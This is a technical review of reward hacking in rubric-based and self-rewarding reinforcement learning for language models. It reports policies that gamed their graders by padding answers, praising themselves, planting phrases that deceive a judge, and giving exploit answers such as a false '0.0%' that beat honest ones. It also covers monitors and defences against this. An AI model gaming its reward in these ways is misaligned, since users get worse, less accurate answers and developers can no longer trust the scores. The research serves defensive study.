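Self-praise did the most harm on both tests. But on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares responses, the self-praising policy trained on general instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that some exploits match the preferences of the benchmark's judge. A general benchmark could therefore fail to detect this harm. The bonus in these runs was worth half the rubric scale, so a weaker natural bias might take longer to cause similar harm.

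### What rubrics leave out

Even a verifier that applies a rubric well can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

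| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters over training. The judges had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate response, which may have exaggerated the preference for the original model. The fall in correctness also seems to come partly from length. For a given prompt, responses that met more of the criteria about what to include tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims.

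The loss was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. The prompts may matter more, since the trained policy's responses on HealthBench were only 1.7 times as long as the original model's.

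The result also depends on the subject and the judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared rubric-trained policies with the original model without seeing a rubric. In medicine, one judge preferred the original model in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred it in 1% and the other in 90%. For writing tasks, both almost always preferred the trained policy.

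Mahmoud and colleagues point to an imbalance in the medical rubrics, where criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight and criteria for being correct or avoiding something carried 8.6%. Over training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria, by weight, to 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the correctness and avoidance criteria. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

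An invented rubric with the same 90% imbalance shows how padding pays. A user asks how to treat a small burn on the hand. The criteria and their weights are:

- tells the user to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes (5)
- tells the user to cover it with a clean dressing (4)
- explains the different degrees of burns (4)
- recommends seeing a health professional if worried (3)
- uses headings (2)
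- contains no false medical statements (2)

One reply gives the advice about water and the dressing but also falsely claims that butter helps a burn heal. It scores 9/20, or 0.45. Removing that claim raises the score to 11/20, or 0.55. Keeping it and adding the degrees of burns, the disclaimer and headings instead raises the score to 18/20, or 0.90.

If the policy writes these three replies as a group, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.95, −0.43 and +1.38. Training then makes the short, accurate reply less likely and the padded, false one more likely, even though the verifier made no mistakes.

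*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested how a real rubric reward responds to edits of the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an additional item without analysing it raised the score by an average of 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it. After training on such a reward, a policy answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both criteria that physicians wrote for the case, one of which required the answer to give a referral to care without burying it in verbose text.

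### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate the probability that the policy assigns to these responses with and without the rubric in its instructions:

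gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the responses. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it. The gap of −0.3 means that a typical token is e^(−0.3), or 0.74, times as likely without the rubric. If training raises the first average to −0.65 and the second stays the same, the gap shrinks to −0.15. The policy has become more likely to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

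This comparison is useful because the policy meets many more criteria when it can see them. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored responses written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, but never scored the policy's ordinary responses above 0.38. The gap measures how far those ordinary responses are from a high-scoring and fairly stable target.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, around the time the panel's score peaked, while the verifier's own score kept rising until about the end. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was smallest would have given a panel score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have given a score 0.45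 to 1.81 points below the best, so the benefit of using the gap was small.

The signal can detect verifier errors but not omissions from the rubric, because its target is a response written to satisfy that rubric. With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

Changes in the responses may provide a more general warning of exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent that searches CHERRL's training logs for habits that spread over time. The agent is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted preferences. Its best version estimated the start of exploitation to within an average of 20 steps of the reference point. Simpler monitors, which examined samples from each checkpoint separately, missed three of the six cases. An invitation to "feel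 free" to ask more questions looks harmless in one answer, and a monitor can only tell that it has become a habit by comparing it with earlier answers.

### Stronger verifiers and more negative criteria

Two possible remedies for these problems are a stronger verifier and added criteria against bad content. A stronger verifier helps, but only partly. When GPT-5.4 judged without the rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 after training with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the science policy trained with the stronger verifier won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model. Better verification would not change the scores in the burn example, because they already assume a perfect verifier.

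Changing the weights is only a partial fix. In that example, the short, accurate reply would beat the padded, false one only if the criterion against false statements were worth more than 9 points instead of 2. Even then, a padded reply without the false statement would get full marks, so the policy would still have an incentive to pad.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two changes to the medical rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues. They trained the same starting policy but used a newer verifier, Qwen3.6-35B. In one run, they added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the response to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. In another, they increased the weights of existing criteria that penalize bad content. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained policies with the starting policy without seeing the rubrics.

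| Reward | Win rate against the original model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on criteria against bad content | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric combined with a precision score | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Neither change to the criteria came close to solving the problem. One response from the policy trained on the ordinary rubric answers a question about coughing and allergies, signs off as "Qwen", and then starts again. It suggests the antihistamine cetirizine in four places before it breaks off.

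A yes-or-no criterion that requires every claim to be correct only weakly discourages false claims in a long response, because once the response has failed, another false claim doesn't lower the score further. Ryu and colleagues also use a precision score, which measures the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, so each unnecessary or incorrect sentence can lower it. They combine it with the rubric score so that a high value for one can't make up for a very low value for the other.

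*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests that adding up criteria also causes the problem, because easy points can make up for a missed decision. It measured appropriateness with physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. Training on an ordinary weighted sum lowered this score from 54.1 to 26.0. Reweighting the criteria left it at 25.3, and making responses 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. The score rose to 34.9 when the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, were grouped so that a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it. That recovers about a third of the loss, so how criteria are combined matters as well as what they mention.

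The precision score counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps satisfy the rubric, so a useful warning that no criterion mentions can lower the reward. Necessity is also hard to judge. The training verifier's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.53 with those of three frontier models, which may give the policy something new to exploit. GPT-5.4 rated the policy trained with the precision score at 4.81 for factual correctness, compared with 3.77 for the policy trained on the ordinary rubric and 4.90 for the original model. The precision score therefore prevented most of the loss of accuracy but didn't make the policy more accurate than the original model.

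## Rubrics written per prompt, fixed rubrics and rubrics that change in training

Language models wrote the medical and science rubrics that policies learned to satisfy by padding their answers. Each prompt had its own rubric, written before training began. Developers could instead write one general rubric for every prompt, or revise the criteria as the policy changes. People can check a short general list carefully, but a trick that satisfies it earns a high score on every prompt. A prompt-specific rubric can name the drug or calculation that a good answer needs, but there are usually too many of these rubrics for people to check. Developers can revise criteria to counter an exploit after it appears, but another model has to notice the exploit first.

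### Fixed and prompt-specific criteria

Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed rubric with four equally weighted criteria: the response is factually correct, answers every essential part of the question, is concise, and meets the user's practical needs. The policy trained on it did worse than policies trained on prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to requirements and common mistakes that general criteria miss. But HealthBench, the medical test, also uses criteria written for each prompt, so it favours a policy trained to satisfy such lists. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the final tests.

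Prompt-specific rubrics work better when their writer can see a reference answer. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, a policy scored 35.9% after training on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, and 32.0% when o3-mini wrote them from the prompts alone. With rubrics written by people, the score was 34.8%. When six models of very different sizes wrote rubrics without reference answers, the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. Training scored 31.7% when the judge instead compared each response with the reference answer and gave one overall score, so turning the reference into criteria worked better than using it directly.

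Developers can also combine per-prompt and fixed criteria. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trains models to follow complex instructions, using generated rubrics and a verifier trained to apply them. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, it also adds the same negative criteria to every rubric to penalize known failures. They note that writing these criteria takes extra work. The full procedure improved instruction following, but that result doesn't show how much the negative criteria contributed.

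### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared all three approaches on one 7-billion-parameter policy. They began with rubrics written by people. At each training step, o3-mini compared eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turned differences the rubric didn't cover into new weighted criteria. About eight new criteria per prompt remained after duplicates were removed, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the responses on the old and new criteria together.

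One of their examples asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives full credit for saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses say this, but one also explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. The rubric gives both the same score, but comparing them could produce a new criterion based on that difference.

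The table shows win rates from separate runs on everyday requests (the first three columns) and expert science questions (the last).

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 |
| One overall score, no criteria | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 | 44.0 |
| Prompt-specific rubrics by o3-mini | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 46.4 |
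| Prompt-specific rubrics by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 57.1 |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the original policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
| The same, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

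Criteria from comparisons gave the best result in every column. But length accounts for much of the gain on AlpacaEval. The policy with the highest uncorrected win rate beats the original policy by 25 points, but by only about 2 after correcting for length. Human-written rubrics alone produced no gain after the correction. Fixed general criteria, taken from Viswanathan and colleagues' work on checklists, did nearly as well as one of the two online versions on the corrected win rate. So a few general criteria may be a simple way to limit padding, even if they make a poor rubric on their own.

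Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. The error in the direction of each training update is then limited by

error ≤ S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S measures how sensitive the policy's output probabilities are to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but only if the criterion really is part of quality and the verifier applies it correctly. The experiment also had no gold judge following the policy through training, so it doesn't show whether the new criteria delayed overoptimization.

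*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) also trains the model that writes the criteria. This generator takes a group of the policy's responses and writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A verifier that stays fixed during training applies them. Training alternates between the generator and the policy, so the generator keeps receiving the policy's latest responses.

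The generator earns one reward for criteria that separate the responses. A criterion that a share p of the responses meets contributes p(1 − p), and the reward is the weighted average of these contributions across the rubric. With eight responses, a criterion that four meet contributes 0.25, one that seven meet contributes 0.11, and one that all eight meet contributes nothing. By itself, this reward would be just as high if the criterion favoured the worse responses. The second reward prevents this by applying the same criteria to other responses whose correct ranking is known. The generator writes the criteria without access to those responses, so it can't tailor the criteria to them.

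With 8-billion-parameter models, DynamicRubric trained better policies than a 70-billion-parameter reward model or fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter generator. Tencent now uses a model trained this way for all AI answers in WeChat Search, after user tests showed more searches, more time spent and more positive reactions. These increases are signs of a useful product, but a policy could also cause them by exploiting what users like.

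*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics for research questions, which its model answers by searching the web and citing passages it finds. Evolving rubrics seem well suited to this task because someone writing a rubric beforehand can't know which sources the model will find.

### Attacks on generated rubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) tests how easily an attacker can exploit generated rubrics. It uses 169 questions that demand a firm conclusion but come with documents that don't support one, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Another 48 questions are answerable and serve as a comparison. Each of the 169 has a certificate that records what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims the documents don't support.

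In the test, a language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an attack, which is an answer meant to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score the attack and an honest answer from 0 to 100. Finally, Claude Opus 5 checks the attack against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if the attack violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer.

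One question calls for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no chance of prevention. The attacking answer, 0.0%, scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents give no basis for a number, scored 36.

| Rubric writer | Exploited, 150 questions | Exploited, 45 hard questions |
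|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Rubrics based on the certificate | | 0% |
| A crude rule that rewards decisive answers | | 64% |

The first column better indicates how common the problem is, because Qin and colleagues chose the hard questions from those that at least two of three earlier models had failed. The zero for rubrics based on the certificate shows that a rubric can block these attacks, but the certificate also defines what counts as a violation, which gave those rubrics an advantage that ordinary rubrics lack.

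Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced exploitation, but not enough to prevent it. On the hard questions, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Whether a rubric can be exploited also depends largely on chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 hard questions, the attacker exploited some of the rubrics but not all of them on 27 questions.

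The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model checks the certificate. With the same rubrics, attacks and scores, it was 33% when Opus 5 checked for violations, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The other two models also flagged all 15 attacks that Opus 5 flagged, so Opus 5 may simply be the most lenient.

The test also doesn't train a policy. Unlike the attacker, a policy in training can't read the rubric. It can try many responses and learn from their scores, but it would probably take longer to find the "0.0%" answer.

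### Repairing a rubric before training

RubricArmor uses similar attacks to improve rubrics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, start with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt, then repeat these steps:

1. An attacker writes a response that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. The verifier checks that the response really does pass every criterion.
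3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch this flaw and similar ones.
5. The verifier checks that the response now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria.

A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only for "Paris", so a response that says Paris is in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric would also check the location. The revision process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

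On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better response a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for rubrics refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws without writing a response, and to 72.8% when it wrote a passing response without trying to make it bad. The improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark.

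Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 everyday requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, it led the next-best rubrics by 1.5 points for the smallest policy, 1.3 for the largest and 0.3 for the other. It also led the next-best method on a hard subset of HealthBench, by an average of between 0.6 and 1.5 points, although neither the rubric writer nor the policies had used that subset's criteria.

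They call this indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking, which is fair because they didn't follow a policy until its quality fell. The better scores could come from rubrics that describe good answers more accurately but are no harder to exploit. The same model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, also plays every role except the verifier. If it lacks the knowledge to identify a false claim, it will probably miss the error when it acts as the quality judge, and a policy can still earn credit for the claim.

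### Hiding criteria during training

Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric as written but makes the reward less predictable. At each training step, the verifier grades a group of 16 responses on every criterion. The algorithm then ignores a new random selection of the criteria, typically 30 or 50% of them, and calculates the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All 16 responses lose the same criteria because GRPO compares their rewards with each other, and rewards based on different criteria wouldn't be comparable. The verifier grades the full rubric anyway, so this requires no extra grading.

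An exploit that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when the algorithm hides that criterion. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both responses keep an average lead of 2 points. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The training signal is therefore steadier for improvements across several criteria.

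However, the exploit's average lead is the same as the broad improvement's, so it still gets as much reward on average before GRPO rescales the scores. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

The table shows scores from their gold judge, averaged over steps 400 to 600 of training.

| Policy size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
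|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline and does little to raise a policy's best score. With 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's peak was only 0.3 points higher in medicine and 2.3 points higher in science. In science it still fell 16.4 points from that peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who can stop training at the peak would therefore gain much less from dropout than the table suggests. Hiding 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

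Every result comes from a single training run except that of the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which was trained twice. One run scored 26.2, as in the table, and the other scored 23.1, no better than the policy without dropout. Chance could therefore explain all the gains in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, and responses late in training there also looked different between the two policies. Without dropout, every response ran to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

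Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because when one is hidden, the others still reward the same behaviour. If three criteria are equivalent and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and hides each group as a whole, which raises this to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons. But the largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, was measured against the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs, and the stronger one beat both Block Dropout runs.

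### Penalties that change with the policy

Criteria can also protect a scalar reward model. In October 2026, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, introduced Dynalize, which keeps the scalar model's score as the main reward but subtracts points for habits that the policy seems to be exploiting:

reward = scalar model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the response triggers

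Every five training steps, GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for habits that appear in responses to at least two prompts and seem to earn high scores. It can then add one penalty, for example for asking several questions at once in a counselling session. A smaller judge checks every response against the current penalties, and the method drops a penalty once no response in a step triggers it.

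A 35-billion-parameter policy was trained for 200 steps on counselling conversations and on short stories. With the scalar model alone, the reward kept rising while scores on outside tests peaked, then fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The table gives scores on MindEval, a test of mental-health conversations, and on EQ-Bench's creative writing test.

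| Reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, steps 150–200 | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Unlike dropout, the penalties clearly raised the best score as well as later scores. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded MindEval, so its grades might have favoured policies that avoided what it had penalized. But grades from another model, Kimi-K3, showed nearly the same difference late in training, 3.59 against 4.05.

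Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the scalar model. They used the counselling penalties to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. Each pair contained a high-scoring response that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one. They then retrained the model on these pairs and the original examples, which numbered roughly 30,000. A policy trained on the new model exploited it as well, mostly through different habits. This supports the idea that when developers fix some exploits, policies find others. It also suggests that the main advantage of written penalties is that developers can add new ones during a run without retraining anything.

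The penalties also have limits. A habit that adds more than half a point to the scalar model's score still brings a net gain after the penalty. The penalties also depend on GLM 5.2 identifying a habit as a problem, which it can do only after the habit has begun to spread.

### Testing the defences against one another

Yang, Guo and colleagues provide a rare direct test of two defences, dropout and POW3R. POW3R gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ most. With POW3R, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy had a late gold score of 27.0, lower than the 28.2 it had with no defence. They suggest that responses may differ most on the criteria a policy is learning to exploit, because some responses already use the exploit and others don't. However, their version of POW3R left out two parts of the original method, including the smoothing of weights over time.

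If that explanation is right, DynamicRubric may have the same problem, because it rewards its generator for criteria that split the responses. Its ranked examples should discourage criteria that favour bad responses, but they may not contain an exploit that the policy has just discovered. Tracking an independent gold judge's scores throughout a long run would show whether the examples are enough.

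Most tests of the other defences used weaker baselines. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared RubricArmor with other ways of writing rubrics, but not with dropout or online revision, and Baldo and colleagues compared their penalties with the scalar model alone. The typical gain is a few points, on policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer except in the penalty experiments, and each group used different tasks and judges. These results are too limited to rank the methods, but combinations are worth trying because RubricArmor works before training, dropout changes which criteria count at each step, and online revision adds criteria that the first two methods can't supply.

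## When a model judges its own outputs

In most of the experiments so far, the judge was a different model from the policy, and often a larger one. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use, and human labels are expensive. One alternative is to have the policy score its own responses.

### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a frozen reward model limits how far a policy can improve, whereas a model that also does the judging might get better at both jobs. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They then repeated these steps:

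1. A fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy scores each response from 0 to 5, with a short justification. It does this three times, and the average counts.
4. The best and worst responses to each prompt form a pair, and DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

Over two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings of other responses rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although neither round added examples of judging.

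But the average response more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the higher win rate. The judge also got no better in the last round at reserving its top score for the responses people liked best. Before that round, 44.3% of the responses it scored a perfect 5 were ones people had ranked first, compared with 43.2% afterward. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off and left open whether the loop leads to reward hacking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports a longer run of the same loop with an 8-billion-parameter model, in which response length stayed nearly constant. The win rate rose by 4.5 points in the third round but only 0.6 in the fourth.

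Later methods differ in what supplies the reward. Some use a frozen self-judge, a copy of the starting policy that never changes. Others use a live self-judge, which is the current policy, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. Still others use no judge and reward agreement instead. The policy answers a question many times, and the most common answer earns the reward.

### Why errors can feed themselves

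If a policy has wrongly learned that butter helps a burn heal, it may recommend butter, and a copy of that policy acting as the judge will probably accept the advice. Shared factual errors therefore tend to have high exposure, because the policy produces them often and the judge usually accepts them.

If the judge is a frozen copy of the model, its errors stay the same, though the policy can find them at any point in the run. Training can change those errors when the current policy judges its own outputs. A policy that learns to write confident claims might become more likely to accept such claims, or it might become better at recognizing when they are wrong.

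The main argument for self-judging is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding a way to make 19 from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but checking that (7 × 3) − 2 works takes only a moment. A developer can make checking even easier by giving the judge a rubric that the policy can't see. Neither advantage helps much if the judge lacks the knowledge to recognize an error.

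### Rewarding the majority answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that if a policy is rewarded for giving the majority answer, the probability of the answer it already gives most often approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is correct. Each response receives a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer in the sample and 0 otherwise.

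Suppose a policy answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, and correctly 40% of the time. In a sample of 15 responses, the wrong answer wins the majority vote 79% of the time, so training usually makes it more common. Once the wrong answer's share reaches 70%, it wins 95% of votes, and at 80% it wins 99.6%, so the correct answer soon earns almost no reward.

The same process helps on questions where the most likely answer is correct. If that holds for 70% of questions and each question is learned separately, accuracy can rise to 70%, which majority voting would have achieved without any training. In practice, training on one question also affects the others, so a policy could learn to answer "0" to every mathematics problem and earn the full reward because its answers would always agree.

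Zhang, Yao and colleagues saw performance collapse as training on majority votes continued. In their benchmarks, however, a majority-vote method performed about as well as training with correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 67.8% on competition mathematics when trained with majority votes and 67.4% when trained with GRPO and an answer key. A majority reward can therefore work for a while, particularly when the policy is already right more often than not.

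Their own method, CoVo, also rewards the path to the answer. After each step of a solution, it checks whether the policy gives that solution's final answer a higher probability than the answers reached in other attempts. On a general-knowledge test, it did so after an average of 82% of the steps in correct solutions and 24% in incorrect ones. CoVo was more stable than majority voting, but its main signal still comes from the policy's own probabilities, so a policy that is confident in a wrong answer from the first step would score well.

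*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an even more direct version, in which the reward is the log-probability the policy assigns to its own response. This reward can be used for essays, where no two responses match and so there is no majority to count, but it too favours whatever the policy already tends to write.

### Accuracy that rises, then collapses

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics and had the same model, as it changed during training, judge its own solutions. After each solution, they asked the model "Is the answer correct?" and set the reward to the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". The judge had no answer key, but the researchers used one to measure accuracy.

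Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with direct rewards for correct answers. Some of this gain may have come from the model learning the required format, since only answers placed in a box counted. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the live judge.

When training continued with the live judge, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. They repeated the final answer or included phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". This resembles the self-praise that policies learned when researchers deliberately added a bonus for it, although no one had added such a bonus here.

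Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the live judge's reward with rewards from three frozen models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found phrasing that most of the judges accepted.

Giving the judge some of the correct answers worked better. The researchers put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a random share of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers for 10% of problems and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

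The logarithm in the reward may explain why 1% is enough. Suppose a deceptive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 when the judge has no answer key. That adds 0.04 to the reward. When the judge can see that the answer is wrong, the probability might fall from 0.99 to 0.0001, which lowers the reward by 9.2. Averaged over all problems, the phrase adds about 0.04 and subtracts about 0.09, so it lowers the reward overall.

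This explanation also depends on a change the researchers made to GRPO. They left out the division by the standard deviation, so a very large penalty kept its full size. Standard GRPO would shrink the penalty, and a judge that scores from 0 to 9 couldn't give one that large. A developer using standard GRPO or such a judge might need known answers for more than 1% of problems.

### Small judges and a stronger one

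In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) found that whether a policy exploits a self-judge can depend on the judge's instructions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on number puzzles like the one above, with a frozen copy as the judge. To make manipulation harder, they showed the judge only the policy's final answer, not its explanation.

Researchers tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With three of them, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from the results of a program that checked the arithmetic. With the fourth and most explicit set, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when the program supplied the reward. But the researchers had refined these instructions over several attempts, using the program to see which versions failed. A developer working on medical advice or fiction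 would have no such program to test instructions against.

When the loop was applied to calculus, the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote practice integrals, solved them and judged its own solutions. Its score on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee rose by 8 percentage points to 43% and then levelled off. The exam has only 20 problems, so the gain amounts to fewer than two additional correct answers.

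In another run, GPT-4o judged a different 7-billion-parameter policy, one trained on the outputs of a DeepSeek reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 42% on the exam, below the policy's starting score of 50%, yet the policy reached 67%, so a judge can be useful even when it is worse at the task than the policy. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to the wording of its instructions and harder to deceive. Integrals suit this arrangement because differentiating the answer is a reliable way to check it. The run ended early because of its cost, while the policy was still improving, so it doesn't show how long GPT-4o would have remained a reliable judge.

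### Grading oneself with a hidden rubric

For open-ended tasks, a rubric can give a self-judge information that the policy lacks. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. Another model read published papers and extracted a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each. The policy saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the starting model graded the plan against the rubric, and gave credit for an item only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. Plans over 750 words lost points because plans had grown longer and longer in early runs.

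The self-graded score rose throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the same plans with the same rubrics. Its scores agreed with the self-graded ones at first but began to diverge around step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the self-graded score. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100.

They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare that model's plans with the original model's on 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. So both human experts and stronger models saw the early gains.

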